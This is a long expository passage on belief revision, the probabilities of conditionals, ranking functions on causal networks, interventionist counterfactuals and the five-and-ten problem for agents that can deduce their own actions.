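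Lewis returned to the proof ten years later to close some gaps. One objection was that an agent can't learn just anything. Evidence is usually specific, and if X is specific, "not X" is vague, so perhaps nobody learns exactly "not X". Lewis (1986), in *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities II*, therefore assumes only a finite list of mutually exclusive pieces of evidence, one of which the agent will receive. If X is on the list, every other item rules it out. The sum now runs over the whole list instead of over X and ¬X, but it still has one term equal to P(X) and the rest are zero.

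A second objection was that sensible people never become completely certain of their evidence, because they might be mistaken about it. Lewis accepts this for ordinary people and replaces conditioning with Jeffrey's rule, which raises the probability of the evidence by some amount x that stops short of certainty. The probability of any fixed proposition, including the conditional, then changes in proportion to x. But a conditional probability is one such probability divided by another, so its graph against x is curved unless A is equally probable with and without the evidence. The two therefore can't stay equal over a whole range of values of x, and the thesis fails again.

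Richard Bradley showed in 2000 that a much weaker condition, modelled on Preservation, also leads to triviality. It requires only that if an agent hasn't ruled out A and is certain that X is false, it gives "if A, then X" probability zero. The button example shows why this condition is wrong for a decision-maker. Suppose the agent is certain that the bell was silent and thinks only two worlds are possible, each with probability 0.5. In one the button works and nobody pressed it, and in the other the button is dead and the agent's sleeve pressed it. If the agent supposes indicatively that the sleeve pressed the button, it should be certain that the bell didn't ring, so zero is correct. But to judge whether pressing was worthwhile, it should give "if I had pressed it, the bell would have rung" a probability of 0.5, because this counterfactual is true only in the world where the button works.

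### The conditional that imaging matches

Under imaging the match that Lewis refuted for conditioning holds by definition, since P(X ‖ A) is just the probability of Stalnaker's conditional.

Lewis also proved a converse at the end of *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities* (1976). Suppose a method of supposing A turns each P into a new function P_A, and there is a conditional whose probability under P always equals P_A(X). An agent certain of one world, w, gives every proposition probability 0 or 1, including the conditional, so P_A(X) is 0 or 1 for every X. P_A must therefore put all its probability on a single world. If we call that world the closest A-world to w, the conditional is true at w exactly when X is true at that world, which makes it Stalnaker's conditional. It follows that the method is imaging for every other agent too, because a proposition's probability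 is the sum of the probabilities of the worlds where it is true. This argument is the counterpart of the one that led from the Ramsey test to U8.

Neither argument shows that the agent has chosen the closest worlds well. The Stanford Encyclopedia borrows an example from Dorothy Edgington about a hundred straws, of which 90 are 10 cm long, one is 11 cm and nine are 20 cm. Someone has drawn one, and we consider the conditional "if it is longer than 10 cm, it is shorter than 15 cm". Only one of the ten longer straws fits, so the conditional probability is 0.1. If the closest worlds are those where the straw's length differs least, imaging moves the probability of every 10 cm straw to the 11 cm one and gives 0.91. Now suppose the agent can draw again until it gets a straw longer than 10 cm. The chance that this straw is under 15 cm is 0.1, so an agent that imaged by length would badly overvalue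 the act, even though its conditional has exactly the right formal relation to its probability.

### Weakening the test or monotonicity

Many philosophers have tried to keep both Preservation and something like the Ramsey test. An early idea was to weaken the test. Under AGM, revising by something already believed changes nothing, so the original test requires anyone who believes both p and q to accept "if p, then q", even if p is about London and q about Aristotle. *Variations on the Ramsey test* (Gärdenfors 1987) formulates weaker tests without this consequence and proves that they lead to the same triviality when combined with Preservation.

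Rott's 1986 version would appeal to a decision-maker. The agent accepts "if p, then q" when it believes q after revising by p but not after revising by ¬p, so the accepted conditionals show what p makes a difference to. The detective example refutes this version too. The first detective believes that John acted alone if he supposes that John and Mary did not both do it, but not if he supposes that they did, so he accepts the conditional by Rott's standard. The second accepts the corresponding conditional about Mary. If the supervisor adopts both conditionals, he contradicts himself as before.

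Tennant (2008), in *Belief-Revision, the Ramsey Test, Monotonicity, and the So-Called Impossibility Results*, blames the impossibility result on how monotonicity is stated. The two detectives only add the supposition to their beliefs, while the supervisor has to give something up. Tennant reserves the word "revision" for changes like the supervisor's, where the input contradicts the old beliefs, and applies monotonicity only to those. Monotonicity then no longer relates the supervisor's new beliefs to the detectives', and Tennant proves that it is consistent with a slightly adjusted version of AGM.

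The result is sound, but it helps a decision-maker only with acts she has already ruled out. An agent could, for example, use update for acts it is sure it won't perform and AGM revision for the rest. This policy would satisfy the six basic AGM postulates and the restricted monotonicity principle. But for any input it has not ruled out, the agent would still make the mistake about the robot and the two lights.

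Ismail gives up closure instead. He works with software that stores a finite set of explicit beliefs and the reasons for them, and its logic doesn't let it infer "John or Mary did it" from "John did it" alone. A program that learns a specific fact then needn't acquire every belief that a vaguer report would have given it, so the inclusions the theorem relies on can fail. This is realistic for computers, but a logically perfect agent would still face the original problem.

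### Conditionals that depend on the believer

Lindström keeps Preservation and the Ramsey test by letting the proposition a conditional expresses vary with the speaker's beliefs. Someone who knows that Bizet was French, and doesn't know where Verdi came from, can truly say that if they were compatriots, Verdi was French. Someone who knows only that Verdi was Italian can truly say that if they were compatriots, Bizet was Italian. In Lindström's view the two speakers don't disagree, because closeness between worlds depends on what each speaker believes.

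He therefore reformulates the postulates so that K contains only factual beliefs, which are sentences without conditionals. A second set, E(K), contains everything that an agent with those factual beliefs accepts, including conditionals. In the following table, p and q are factual sentences, but the Ramsey test also applies to conditionals.

| Postulate | Reformulated version |
|---|---|
| Success | p ∈ K ∗ p |
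| Consistency | If K and p are each consistent, so is K ∗ p |
| Preservation | If p is consistent with K, then K ⊆ K ∗ p |
| Revision by conjunction | If q is consistent with K ∗ p, then K ∗ (p ∧ q) = (K ∗ p) + q |
| Ramsey test | p ⇒ q ∈ E(K) exactly when q ∈ E(K ∗ p) |

Lindström proves that an agent can satisfy all of these at once. He gives each belief state its own system of Grove's spheres and uses those spheres to evaluate conditionals at every world the state leaves open. Monotonicity for factual beliefs no longer follows. The supervisor has all the detectives' factual beliefs but needn't accept their conditionals, so he can revise by {2, 3} according to his own ordering.

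Monotonicity still holds for the larger sets: if E(K) ⊆ E(K′), then E(K ∗ p) ⊆ E(K′ ∗ p). This does not bring back the paradox, because deriving a contradiction would require a supervisor who accepts all the conditionals of both detectives. As Lindström points out, the proof now shows only that there can be no such supervisor. Rott had reached a similar view, arguing that once a language has nested conditionals, no belief set can be strictly larger than another, because an agent who gains a belief must give up some conditional that amounts to "it might not be so".

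Lewis's theorem has the same loophole. He remarks in his 1986 paper that his arguments don't apply to a conditional whose meaning varies with the agent's probability function. Bacon (2014), in *Stalnaker’s Thesis in Context*, develops a version of this idea in which the meaning depends on the evidence salient in the conversation, and uses models to prove that the thesis is then consistent.

These conditionals are less useful to store or pass on. When the first detective tells the supervisor "if they did not both do it, John did it alone", the supervisor can't simply add the sentence to his beliefs, because it would express something else if he said it. To know whom to suspect if the laboratory rules out joint guilt, he has to do his own revision by comparing the evidence against John with the evidence against Mary.

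### Conditionals that are not beliefs

Isaac Levi concluded, more radically, that conditionals of this kind are neither true nor false. Accepting one shows how an agent is disposed to change its beliefs, and doesn't add a further belief. In the theory he developed with Horacio Arló-Costa, the belief set K contains only factual sentences, and a separate set lists the conditionals that K supports. A larger K needn't support all the conditionals that a smaller one does, so the theorem's proof fails at the same step as in Lindström's theory. Lindström objects that Levi's test gives no way to evaluate a conditional inside another conditional, such as "if I press, then if I also open the window, someone will hear the bell".

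Levi's view also leaves unclear what it means to think a conditional 70% likely. Hájek (2014) observes that for nearly all other sentences truth comes first and probability second, and that theories of conditionals often reverse the order. Leitgeb (2012) keeps both truth and probability for counterfactuals and distinguishes two degrees of belief: how probable the then-clause is on the supposition of the if-clause, and how probable it is that the counterfactual is true. He proves a further triviality result, which shows that the two can't always be equal.

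Lewis eventually adopted Frank Jackson's theory that an indicative conditional has the truth conditions of the material conditional, but that by using "if" the speaker signals that she would still believe the material conditional after learning the if-clause. This explains how someone can say "Fred will not study, and if he does he still won't pass". An agent could similarly store material conditionals and mark the ones it would still believe after learning their if-clauses. The marks would record how the agent is disposed to revise its beliefs, so it would have to recheck them whenever it learned something new.

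### Storing and computing

The theorems therefore show that an agent that chooses by revision or conditioning can't turn the results of its suppositions into ordinary beliefs, with a fixed meaning, that it keeps as it learns. It can still make the suppositions. To compare pressing the button with leaving it alone, the agent revises by "I press", works out the value of what it would then believe, returns to its original beliefs and does the same for "I don't press". It never needs "if I press, the bell rings" as a member of K. For a plan with two steps it can revise twice, so it doesn't need nested conditionals either.

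Computing each answer afresh keeps the agent from relying on outdated conditionals, but it doesn't improve the answers. If the ordering makes the robot light room A, the agent will repeat that mistake every time it computes the answer.

A causal decision theorist has more freedom, because the conditionals that match update and imaging are ordinary propositions. The agent that was 70% sure of the wiring can store "if I pressed, the bell would ring" with that probability. If an engineer assures it that the conditional is true, the probability rises to 1 and the value of pressing rises from 6 to 9. In a doctoral dissertation on conditionals and causation, Guenther proposes a general method for learning from such remarks by imaging on the Stalnaker conditional itself. He extends imaging as Jeffrey extended conditioning, so the method also works when the agent doesn't fully trust its informant.

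Lindström limits the Ramsey test to the other kind of conditional, which expresses how we would change our beliefs given new information. The theorems of Gärdenfors and Lewis show that an agent cannot store conditionals of that kind as ordinary beliefs. The agent can store the causal theorist's conditionals, but it has to get them from what it knows about buttons, bells and wires.

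## Belief rankings on a causal network

A causal network represents what an agent knows about how things like buttons and bells are connected. It has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly influences, and no chain of arrows leads back to its starting point. Goldszmidt and Pearl (1996), in *Qualitative probabilities for default reasoning, belief revision, and causal modeling*, combine such networks with degrees of belief. Their agent follows one rule when it learns that something is true and another when it makes it true, and both rules use the same network.

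### Degrees of surprise

A ranking function, written κ, gives every possible world a whole number for how surprised the agent would be to find itself there. At least one world must have rank 0, and the agent believes whatever is true in all the worlds of rank 0. A sentence has the rank of the least surprising world where it is true. If κ(p) is 1 or more, the agent believes that p is false, and a higher number means a firmer belief. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn was the first to study these functions. Conditional ranks come from subtraction:

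κ(q | p) = κ(p and q) − κ(p)

When the agent learns p, it drops the worlds where p is false and subtracts κ(p) from the ranks of the others, so that the least surprising remaining worlds have rank 0. This is revision by Grove's spheres with a number attached to each sphere.

Goldszmidt and Pearl treat ranks as orders of magnitude. If ε is a very small probability, a world of rank n has a probability of roughly εⁿ. With ε at one in a hundred, rank 1 means about 1% and rank 2 about 0.01%. Multiplying probabilities then becomes adding ranks, and adding probabilities becomes taking the lowest rank, because the largest probability is far larger than the rest. A drawback is that small risks never add up to a large one, however many there are. Goldszmidt and Pearl accept this because it keeps the agent's beliefs closed under logic, which a probability threshold can't guarantee.

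Ranks also work for acts the agent is sure it won't perform. According to *Belief Revision II* (2013), one can always choose a ranking function that gives every consistent proposition a finite rank, whereas probability theory has no such guarantee. The agent at the reception desk can therefore firmly disbelieve "I press" and still have ranks conditional on it.

### The dead battery

Goldszmidt and Pearl contrast the reports "the battery was found to be dead" and "someone deliberately drained the battery dead". Only the first suggests that the driver left the headlights on. A network with one arrow, from the headlights to the battery, and some illustrative numbers can show how their rules distinguish the two reports. Leaving the lights on has surprise 1. If the lights were on, a dead battery has surprise 0 and a live battery has surprise 1. If they were off, a dead battery has surprise 2 and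 a live battery has surprise 0.

The rank of a whole world is the sum of such terms, one for each variable given its direct causes, which are its "parents" in the graph:

κ(ω) = Σ κ(xᵢ | parents of Xᵢ in ω)

Goldszmidt and Pearl call a ranking with this property stratified. Each term represents a separate mechanism, so two independent breakdowns are more surprising than one.

| World | Rank at first | After finding the battery dead | After draining it |
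|---|---|---|---|
| Lights off, battery live | 0 + 0 = 0 | Excluded | Excluded |
| Lights on, battery dead | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Lights off, battery dead | 0 + 2 = 2 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| Lights on, battery live | 1 + 1 = 2 | Excluded | Excluded |

At first the agent believes that the lights were off and the battery is live. If it finds the battery dead, it subtracts 1 from both remaining worlds and concludes that the lights were left on. For an act, written do(x), it subtracts a different amount from each world where x is true, and excludes all the others:

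κ after do(x) = κ(ω) − κ(x | parents of X in ω)

The subtraction removes only one term from the sum, the one for the mechanism that the act overrides. When someone drains the battery, the agent subtracts 2 from the rank of the world where the lights were off, because a dead battery was surprising there. It subtracts nothing from the rank of the world where the lights were on. The agent still believes that the lights were off.

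The rule follows from adding a new variable to the graph, with an arrow to X and three values: "do x", "do not-x" and "idle". When it is "idle", X depends on its usual causes. When it is "do x", x has surprise 0 whatever those causes are, and not-x is impossible. Conditioning on "do x" in this larger network gives the formula above, so supposing an act is a kind of conditioning, on the act rather than its result. In AGM revision, the modeler had to write a separate sentence for the robot's trip by hand, but a network provides such a sentence for every variable, even for acts nobody considered when drawing the graph.

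No arrow leads into the new variable, so an act is never evidence about anything earlier. If an agent's character influences both its choice and the prediction in Newcomb's problem, supposing do(one box) cuts the choice off from character and leaves the agent's opinion about the contents of the closed box unchanged. The rule therefore agrees with causal decision theory. For a variable with no parents, such as the button in a simple model of the desk, acting and observing give the same result.

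### Keys and batteries

An earlier system by the same authors had no causal structure, and it failed. The agent started from if-then rules and gave every world the lowest rank the rules allowed, so it treated each situation as a serious possibility unless a rule forced it not to. This is another way of assuming as little as possible.

Suppose the rules are that the car starts if the driver turns the key, and that it doesn't start if the driver turns the key and the battery is dead. In the lowest ranking, a dead battery and turning the key each have rank 0, but together they have rank 1. The agent therefore has no opinion about the battery until it supposes that it turns the key, and then it concludes that the battery is charged.

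This can't happen in a stratified ranking. No arrow connects the key and the battery, so their joint rank must be the sum of their separate ranks. Since turning the key normally starts the car, a dead battery must be surprising, and it has rank 1 whether or not anyone turns the key. This ranking isn't the lowest one, and the agent needs to know that turning the key doesn't charge the battery to prefer it.

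### One caretaker, two lights

The two-room example fits on a network if the lights have a common cause. Suppose a caretaker either switched both lights on this morning or left both off, and neither would be surprising. An arrow runs from the caretaker's choice to each light, and a light that doesn't match that choice has surprise 1. Four of the eight worlds have B's light on:

| World | Rank at first | After a snapshot of B's light | After the robot lights B |
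|---|---|---|---|
| Caretaker chose on; both on | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Caretaker chose on; only B on | 1 | 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Caretaker chose off; only B on | 1 | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Caretaker chose off; both on | 2 | 2 | 2 − 1 = 1 |

After the snapshot, only "both on" has rank 0, so the agent believes that A's light is on. After the robot's trip, "both on" and "only B on" each have rank 0, so the agent has no opinion about A's light. It keeps its belief that the caretaker treated the lights alike, but no longer uses it to infer anything from B's light. If a wire ran from B's switch to A's lamp, the graph would have another arrow, and A's light could come on as an effect of the trip.

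### Closeness as the fewest interventions

Goldszmidt and Pearl describe their rule as the ranking counterpart of imaging, and they use the graph to decide which worlds are closest. World u is closer to w than world v is if the interventions that would turn w into u are a proper subset of those that would turn w into v.

When lights A and B are unconnected, getting from "both off" to "only B on" takes one intervention, on B. Getting to "both on" takes two, one on each light, so "only B on" is closer. If a wire runs from B to A, turning on B also turns on A. "Both on" then takes one intervention, while "only B on" takes two, because A must be kept off. "Both on" is now closer, although the worlds are the same and differ in the same facts.

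This also corrects the mistake that came from counting changed facts at the reception desk. If the button works, pressing it brings the ring along, and a press followed by silence would need a second intervention on the bell. Several cases that general laws couldn't settle come out right too:

- The bell needs both a press and a charged battery. A flat battery would take a further intervention, so the battery stays charged and the bell rings.
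- Low pressure moves the barometer's needle and brings the storm. Pushing the needle requires no change in the pressure, so no storm comes.
- Two switches control a lamp. Moving one down puts the lamp out, and keeping the lamp on would require moving the other as well.

Goldszmidt and Pearl report that their rule conforms to Katsuno and Mendelzon's semantics for update, and so satisfies U1 to U8. They had shown this connection earlier, in *Rank-based Systems* (1992). Ten basic sentences give 1,024 worlds, and update needs an ordering of worlds around each one. With a causal network, the modeler can derive all 1,024 orderings from a graph and ten tables, one for each variable.

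Pearl (2017), in *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals*, connects the same idea with probabilities. He describes an intervention as "mini-surgery" on a causal model, the smallest change that makes x true and leaves the other mechanisms intact. He shows that this is a form of imaging if two conditions hold. Worlds with the same history up to the act must count as equally close, and an excluded world must divide its probability among its closest worlds in proportion to the probabilities they already had. Where ranks subtract, probabilities divide:

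P(w | do(x)) = P(w) / P(x | Z)

Here x is true in w, and Z is the state in w of everything the act can't affect. For example, Alice gave "no fire and no alarm" a probability of 0.995 × 0.85, or about 0.846. When she supposes that the alarm goes off, all of this probability moves to worlds with an alarm and no fire, so the probability of a fire stays at 0.005.

The probabilistic version also gives the robot's trip its correct value of 4, provided the caretaker was equally likely to have chosen on or off and A's light has the same chance of matching either choice.

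The agent still makes a minimal change here, but "minimal" now means keeping as many mechanisms as possible, rather than as many beliefs or particular facts.

### The same ranking with the arrow reversed

None of the revision postulates determines which graph the agent should use, because different graphs can fit the same ranking. In the battery example, suppose the arrow runs from the battery to the headlights. A dead battery now has surprise 1 by itself. Given a dead battery, lights on has surprise 0 and lights off has surprise 1. Given a live battery, lights on has surprise 2 and lights off has surprise 0. Adding these gives the four worlds the same ranks as before.

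An agent with the reversed graph has the same beliefs as the first agent and revises them in the same way after any series of reports. But the battery has no parents in its graph, so it treats draining the battery like finding it dead, and concludes that the lights were on. The AGM and Darwiche–Pearl postulates apply to revisions, so they can't rule out either agent.

Pearl (1993), in *From Conditional Oughts to Qualitative Decision Theory*, calls a graph a Bayesian network of a ranking if it fits the ranking and has no unnecessary arrows. He calls it a causal network only if it also represents the results of acts correctly.

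Goldszmidt and Pearl suggest finding the right arrows by imagining an ideal laboratory where an experimenter could carry out any combination of interventions. A variable's direct causes are the smallest set of other variables such that, once the experimenter has fixed them, no further indirect action changes what the agent should believe about the variable. Identifying these causes already requires some counterfactual knowledge, but the approach is still useful because the questions are local. Someone who knows what drains a battery can draw that part of the graph without thinking about the gearbox, and the agent can then combine the parts to evaluate acts that nobody has considered. Goldszmidt and Pearl conclude that something like a causal network is "a necessary component in any formalism of actions and change".

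### From surprise to advice

Pearl used ranks to explain advice such as "if it is cloudy, you ought to take an umbrella". He takes "you ought to do A if C" to mean that once you know C, doing A has a much higher expected utility than not doing it. He thinks philosophers failed to find a satisfactory logic of "ought" because they treated it separately from belief and causation. For instance, how good wet ground is in a drought depends on whether we found it wet or watered it ourselves.

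Pearl's *A Calculus of Pragmatic Obligation* measures utilities, like probabilities, in orders of magnitude. It uses three grades: −1 for very bad outcomes, 0 for bearable ones and +1 for very good ones. An act gets −1 if some very bad outcome has surprise 0 after it, +1 if a very good outcome has surprise 0 and no very bad one does, and 0 otherwise. The rule is cautious because an act gets −1 even if a very good outcome also has surprise 0. With more grades, one unit of surprise offsets one grade of utility.

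In the umbrella example, rain has surprise 1 under a clear sky and 0 under clouds, and being in the rain without an umbrella has grade −1. When it is cloudy, an agent that does nothing in particular might well end up in the rain without an umbrella, so doing nothing has grade −1. Taking an umbrella has grade 0, so the agent ought to take one.

The same calculation implies that someone without an umbrella on a cloudy day ought to stop the rain. Pearl calls this "certainly useless advice" and suggests extending the network with preconditions that the agent must meet before an act has any effect. So the modeler has to specify what the agent can control as well as what causes what.

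The grades are too coarse for the robot to tell that the trip is a waste, because payoffs of 1, 5 and 10 are all of the same order. Pearl intends his method for substantial improvements, and smaller ones require actual probabilities.

### Acting after an observation

The simple rule for do(x) assumes that the agent hasn't yet observed anything. An observation can rule out worlds that an act would make possible again. For example, an agent that sees a dark room can rule out every world where the light is on, but pressing the switch may lead to one of them. The agent therefore needs to know which of the facts it observed will still hold after it acts.

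Pearl illustrates this with two robots. One complains that it is too dark, and the other tells it to push the switch up. When the first replies that the switch is already up, the second tells it to push the switch down. A normal switch turns the light on when it is up, and an abnormal one, which has surprise 1, does so when it is down. From the darkness alone, the second robot infers that the switch is probably normal and down, so pushing it up should help. Once it learns that the switch is already up, it concludes that the switch is abnormal, so pushing it down should help.

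To get the second answer, the agent must assume that the switch will still be abnormal after the push. If it returned to its general expectations about switches, it would predict a normal switch and a dark room. Pearl therefore assumes that things stay as they are unless something causes them to change, and that an unexplained change adds at least one unit of surprise.

Present causes override this assumption whenever they favour a different value, so its results depend on how the modeler describes those causes. For example, an agent might evaluate a plan to open a valve, which wets the floor, and then close it. Two networks with the same variables and the same arrow can lead it to value the plan differently. If the network records that a floor under a closed valve is normally dry, the agent expects the floor to dry as soon as the valve closes and values the plan at 2. If the network records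 no expectation about the floor when the valve is closed, the agent expects the floor to stay wet and correctly values the plan at −3.

When an agent looks back at a choice, it must also decide what to do with observations of the act's effects. For example, a driver who left her lights on finds the battery dead and asks whether she should have switched them off. If she conditions on "the lights were off" and still holds that the battery is dead, she will conclude that something else drained it and that switching the lights off would have been pointless. Intervening on the lights while keeping the observation leads to the same mistake. To judge her choice, she has to consider a world where the battery is charged and she never found it dead. For other purposes, she might set aside even more of her knowledge and reason from a simpler model of cars that someone without her experience could have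 used.

Networks explain past events better than update does. Update led the woman with the borrowed car to believe that her fuel had vanished just before she looked. In Goldszmidt and Pearl's network example, a gun that was loaded at first is empty much later, and the agent concludes only that it became unloaded at some point in between.

Agents can also be unsure which acts have taken place. *Belief Change with Uncertain Action Histories* (Hunter and Delgrande, 2015) ranks acts and reports as well as states, which removes their earlier assumption that the agent's record of acts is always right. In their example, Bob leaves a cookie on his desk. Alice and then Eve spend time there, and Trent later reports that someone has taken a bite. Bob believes that Trent is honest, and he has shared cookies with Alice before. If "Alice took a bite" has surprise 1, "Eve took a bite" 2 and "Trent is wrong"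 3, Bob blames Alice. Such a ranking helps him work out what happened, but he still needs to know separately what each act does.

### Either-or acts

An intervention sets a variable to a particular value, so do(x or y) has no obvious meaning. In 1993 Pearl took "paint the wall red or blue" to mean that the painter might do either, whatever colour the wall is now, and gave each world the lower of the ranks it has after painting red and after painting blue. On Katsuno and Mendelzon's account, a wall that is already red or blue keeps its colour.

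By 2017 he had become more cautious, and he explains why with an example about taxis. Drivers take 80% of customers to restaurant 1 and 10% to each of restaurants 2 and 3. Some diners have a terrible meal at restaurant 1 and wish they had asked their driver for either of the others. If they exclude restaurant 1 and keep the ratio between the other two, each has a probability of 0.5. But the same percentages would result if a tenth of the drivers always went to restaurant 3, while the rest chose restaurant 1 eight times in nine and restaurant 2 otherwise. In that case, imaging that takes the type of driver into account gives restaurant 2 a probability of 0.9.

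If restaurant 2 is worth 10 to the diners and restaurant 3 is worth nothing, the request is worth 5 on the first calculation and 9 on the second, even though the overall percentages are the same in both. Pearl considers the lack of a definition for disjunctive acts a useful warning, because the result depends on how someone will choose when given fewer options.

Günther's *Disjunctive Antecedents for Causal Models* extends the intervention account to disjunctive if-clauses, partly because he thinks there are disjunctive causes. Rosella and Sprenger's *Causal Modeling Semantics for Counterfactuals with Disjunctive Antecedents* (2023) averages over the different ways of making the if-clause true, giving more weight to models closer to the original. Their weighting restores a measure of closeness where the graph doesn't determine the answer.

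### Interventions or closest worlds?

Pearl objects to Stalnaker and Lewis that a selection function is too general, because it needn't respect the direction of causation or the order of events in time. Adding a causal graph is enough to make it do so. On this view, interventions complete the closest-world account by specifying which worlds are closest.

Gallow argues in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking* that the two accounts conflict. If the laws of nature are deterministic, they and the initial conditions of the universe together determine everything you do. Any world where you choose differently must then either contain a violation of the actual laws (a "miracle") or have different initial conditions. A closest-world theory must count one of these kinds of world as closer, and either choice leads to absurd advice.

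Gallow shows this with a pair of bets adapted from Arif Ahmed. Bet *a* pays $10 if there is no miracle and $0 if there is. Bet *b* pays $1 if there is no miracle and $11 if there is. You are certain that there are no miracles, so you should clearly take *a*. But suppose that, as Lewis held, a different choice would have involved a miracle. If you take *a* and get $10, you must think that *b* would have paid $11. If you take *b* and get $1, you must think that *a* would have paid nothing. So *b* looks better whichever you choose. A similar bet on the initial conditions causes the same trouble for the view that a different choice would have required different initial conditions.

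Gallow solves this by evaluating the counterfactual in a minimally altered causal model. Your choice doesn't influence whether a miracle occurs, so that variable keeps its value when the choice changes, and *a* wins. The same goes for the initial conditions. He still uses closeness between worlds, but only to decide whether a causal model is correct.

In this solution, Gallow accepts that if you had chosen differently, the laws would still have held, and that the initial conditions would have been the same. But he can't accept that both would have been true together, because the laws and initial conditions jointly rule out a different choice. He requires every combination of values for a model's variables to be possible, so no single model can contain the choice, the laws and the initial conditions. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*,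 objects that an agent could then evaluate a bet on the laws and a bet on the initial conditions, but not a single bet that combines them. He also finds it odd that two correct partial models of the world can't be parts of a larger one.

Another of Schwarz's objections applies to interventions in general. In the example, a dam bursts and sweeps away the cars on the valley road. If there had been no cars on the road at that moment, surely nobody would have investigated their mysterious disappearance, because they would never have driven into the valley. But an intervention removes the cars at the moment of the burst and leaves their earlier journey in place, so the model predicts an investigation. In a reply to the post, Gallow suggests that a variable has a value only when its presuppositions hold, such as that cars on a road have driven there.

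Schwarz's *Why would you do that?* describes a similar difficulty with choices. A man who is afraid of heights stays away from the edge of a cliff. If we suppose that he goes to the edge and change his motives to fit, he is no longer afraid and enjoys the view, so it seems that he should have gone. An intervention avoids this by cutting the link between his motives and his choice. But this doesn't answer his question either, because he then walks to the edge while still afraid, as if through a glitch in his brain, and presumably turns back at once and sees a doctor.

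In the discussion, Gallow proposed we presuppose that people choose for reasons, and that those reasons continue to move them while they carry out the act. Schwarz asked what happens when someone has no reason for the act and strong reasons against it. Such an agent would have to overlook its own bizarre mistake or be unable to explain it.

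## When the agent can deduce its own action

In the cases so far, an agent that was sure it would not act could give up that belief when it supposed the act. A computer program that knows its own code may be unable to, because it can deduce what it will do as it would work out a sum. Supposing an act it won't take then contradicts something it can prove. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, use the five-and-ten problem to illustrate this. An agent that cares only about money can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. It should take the ten, but a reasonable-looking program that reasons about itself can take the five.

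### Five dollars or ten

An agent that is sure it will take the 5 can derive both "if I take 10, I get 0" and "if I take 10, I get 10", because a material conditional with a false if-clause is true. This causes harm only if the agent bases its choice on whichever conditional it happens to find.

Demski and Garrabrant's agent does choose that way. Two short programs, one for the agent and one for its surroundings, can each refer to the other's code. The surroundings pay out whatever amount the agent takes. The agent spends a long time looking for a proof of some sentence of the form

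(if I take 5, I get x) and (if I take 10, I get y)

where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof where x is greater than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10. One would expect it to find no such proof and take the 10.

It does find one, by a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □P for "P is provable". Löb showed that if a system of arithmetic can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P:

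□(□P → P) → □P

*Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that if P is a contradiction, this becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem: a system that proves its own consistency also proves a contradiction. Now let P be "if I take 5, I get 5, and if I take 10, I get 0".

1. Suppose P is provable. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the 5, since 5 is more than 0.
2. It then gets 5, so the first half of P is true.
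3. It doesn't take the 10, so the second half is true as well.
4. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true. The agent can prove this much itself, because it knows both programs.
5. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
6. So the agent finds the proof and takes the 5.

The proof has no error, and P is true. Demski and Garrabrant call the proof spurious because the agent rejects the 10 based on a claim that its payoff is low, and that claim is true only because the agent rejects the 10. Thinking for longer doesn't help the agent avoid this.

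Proofs that make their own conclusions true can also be useful. *Math for AI safety* applies the same theorem, Löb's theorem, to a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If two programs can read each other's code, and each is written to cooperate if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate, the theorem implies that both cooperate.

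The forum post *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that such an agent isn't trying to maximise anything, because its programmer told it to look for one arbitrary sentence. The objection has some force, since Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated" by making the 10 the default and the 5 the response to a proof. An agent that instead looks for any proof about what its actions lead to, starting with the shortest, takes the 10 here, because the true payoffs follow from the code in a few steps. But if the environment runs a more complicated program that provably does the same thing, the shortest proof is again spurious.

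### A belief the agent can withdraw

Belief revision does better than this if the agent merely believes that it won't take the 10, say from long habit. It still believes both conditionals about the 10, and when it supposes that it takes the 10, the entrenchment rule has it keep the firmer one. Suppose it ranks the worlds like this:

| World | Rank |
|---|---|
| Takes 5, gets 5 | 0 |
| Takes 10, gets 10 | 1 |
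| Takes 10, gets 0 | 2 |

On this ordering, the agent concludes that it would get 10 if it took the 10, and it changes its mind about taking the 5. It believed "if I take 10, I get 0" only because it believed it wouldn't take the 10, so it gives up both beliefs. The agent would keep the conditional only if the ordering put "takes 10, gets 0" ahead of "takes 10, gets 10".

An ordering by plausibility can do exactly that. In another of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, an agent is confident that it always takes the left path. It could go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, and then it would be insane, with many other bad consequences. The most plausible worlds where it goes right are therefore bad ones, so it goes left. If that is its whole reason for going left, it has made the same mistake as the agent that took the 5. (An intervention, do(right), would leave the circuits alone.)

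Belief revision can still supply a counterfactual when the agent knows its own code, a program X that outputs 5. X's output is a mathematical fact, but the agent runs X only contingently, because someone could have installed another program. "I take the 10" is therefore still logically possible, and the agent can suppose it by giving up the belief that it runs X.

### An act that logic rules out

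Revision fails when the agent supposes that X itself outputs 10, or when it treats the fact that it runs X as beyond doubt. In both cases, the input is a contradiction if we count arithmetic as part of logic.

Success requires the agent to accept the contradiction, and Closure then requires it to accept every sentence in the language, since a contradiction entails them all. The agent believes that it would get 10, that it would get 0 and that it would get a million. AGM's Consistency postulate makes an explicit exception for this case. Katsuno and Mendelzon's U3 likewise guarantees a consistent result only for a consistent input, and U1 leaves no world open because the input is true in none. Imaging moves each world's probability to the closest world where the input is true, but there is no such world. McNamara mentions in a note to *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* that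 Stalnaker's theory needs an extra clause for such cases. Stalnaker's clause selects an "absurd world" where everything is true, which is no more useful to a decision-maker than AGM's answer.

Conditioning divides zero by zero, as it did for any act the agent was sure it wouldn't perform. A causal network still gives an answer, because the modeler has drawn the agent's act as a variable with two possible values and left out the theorem that X outputs 5. Demski and Garrabrant think this is why five-and-ten looks so easy from outside. Anyone who can imagine putting a different agent into the problem has already separated the agent from its surroundings. They consider that separation most of the difficulty, and an agent inside the problem doesn't start with it.

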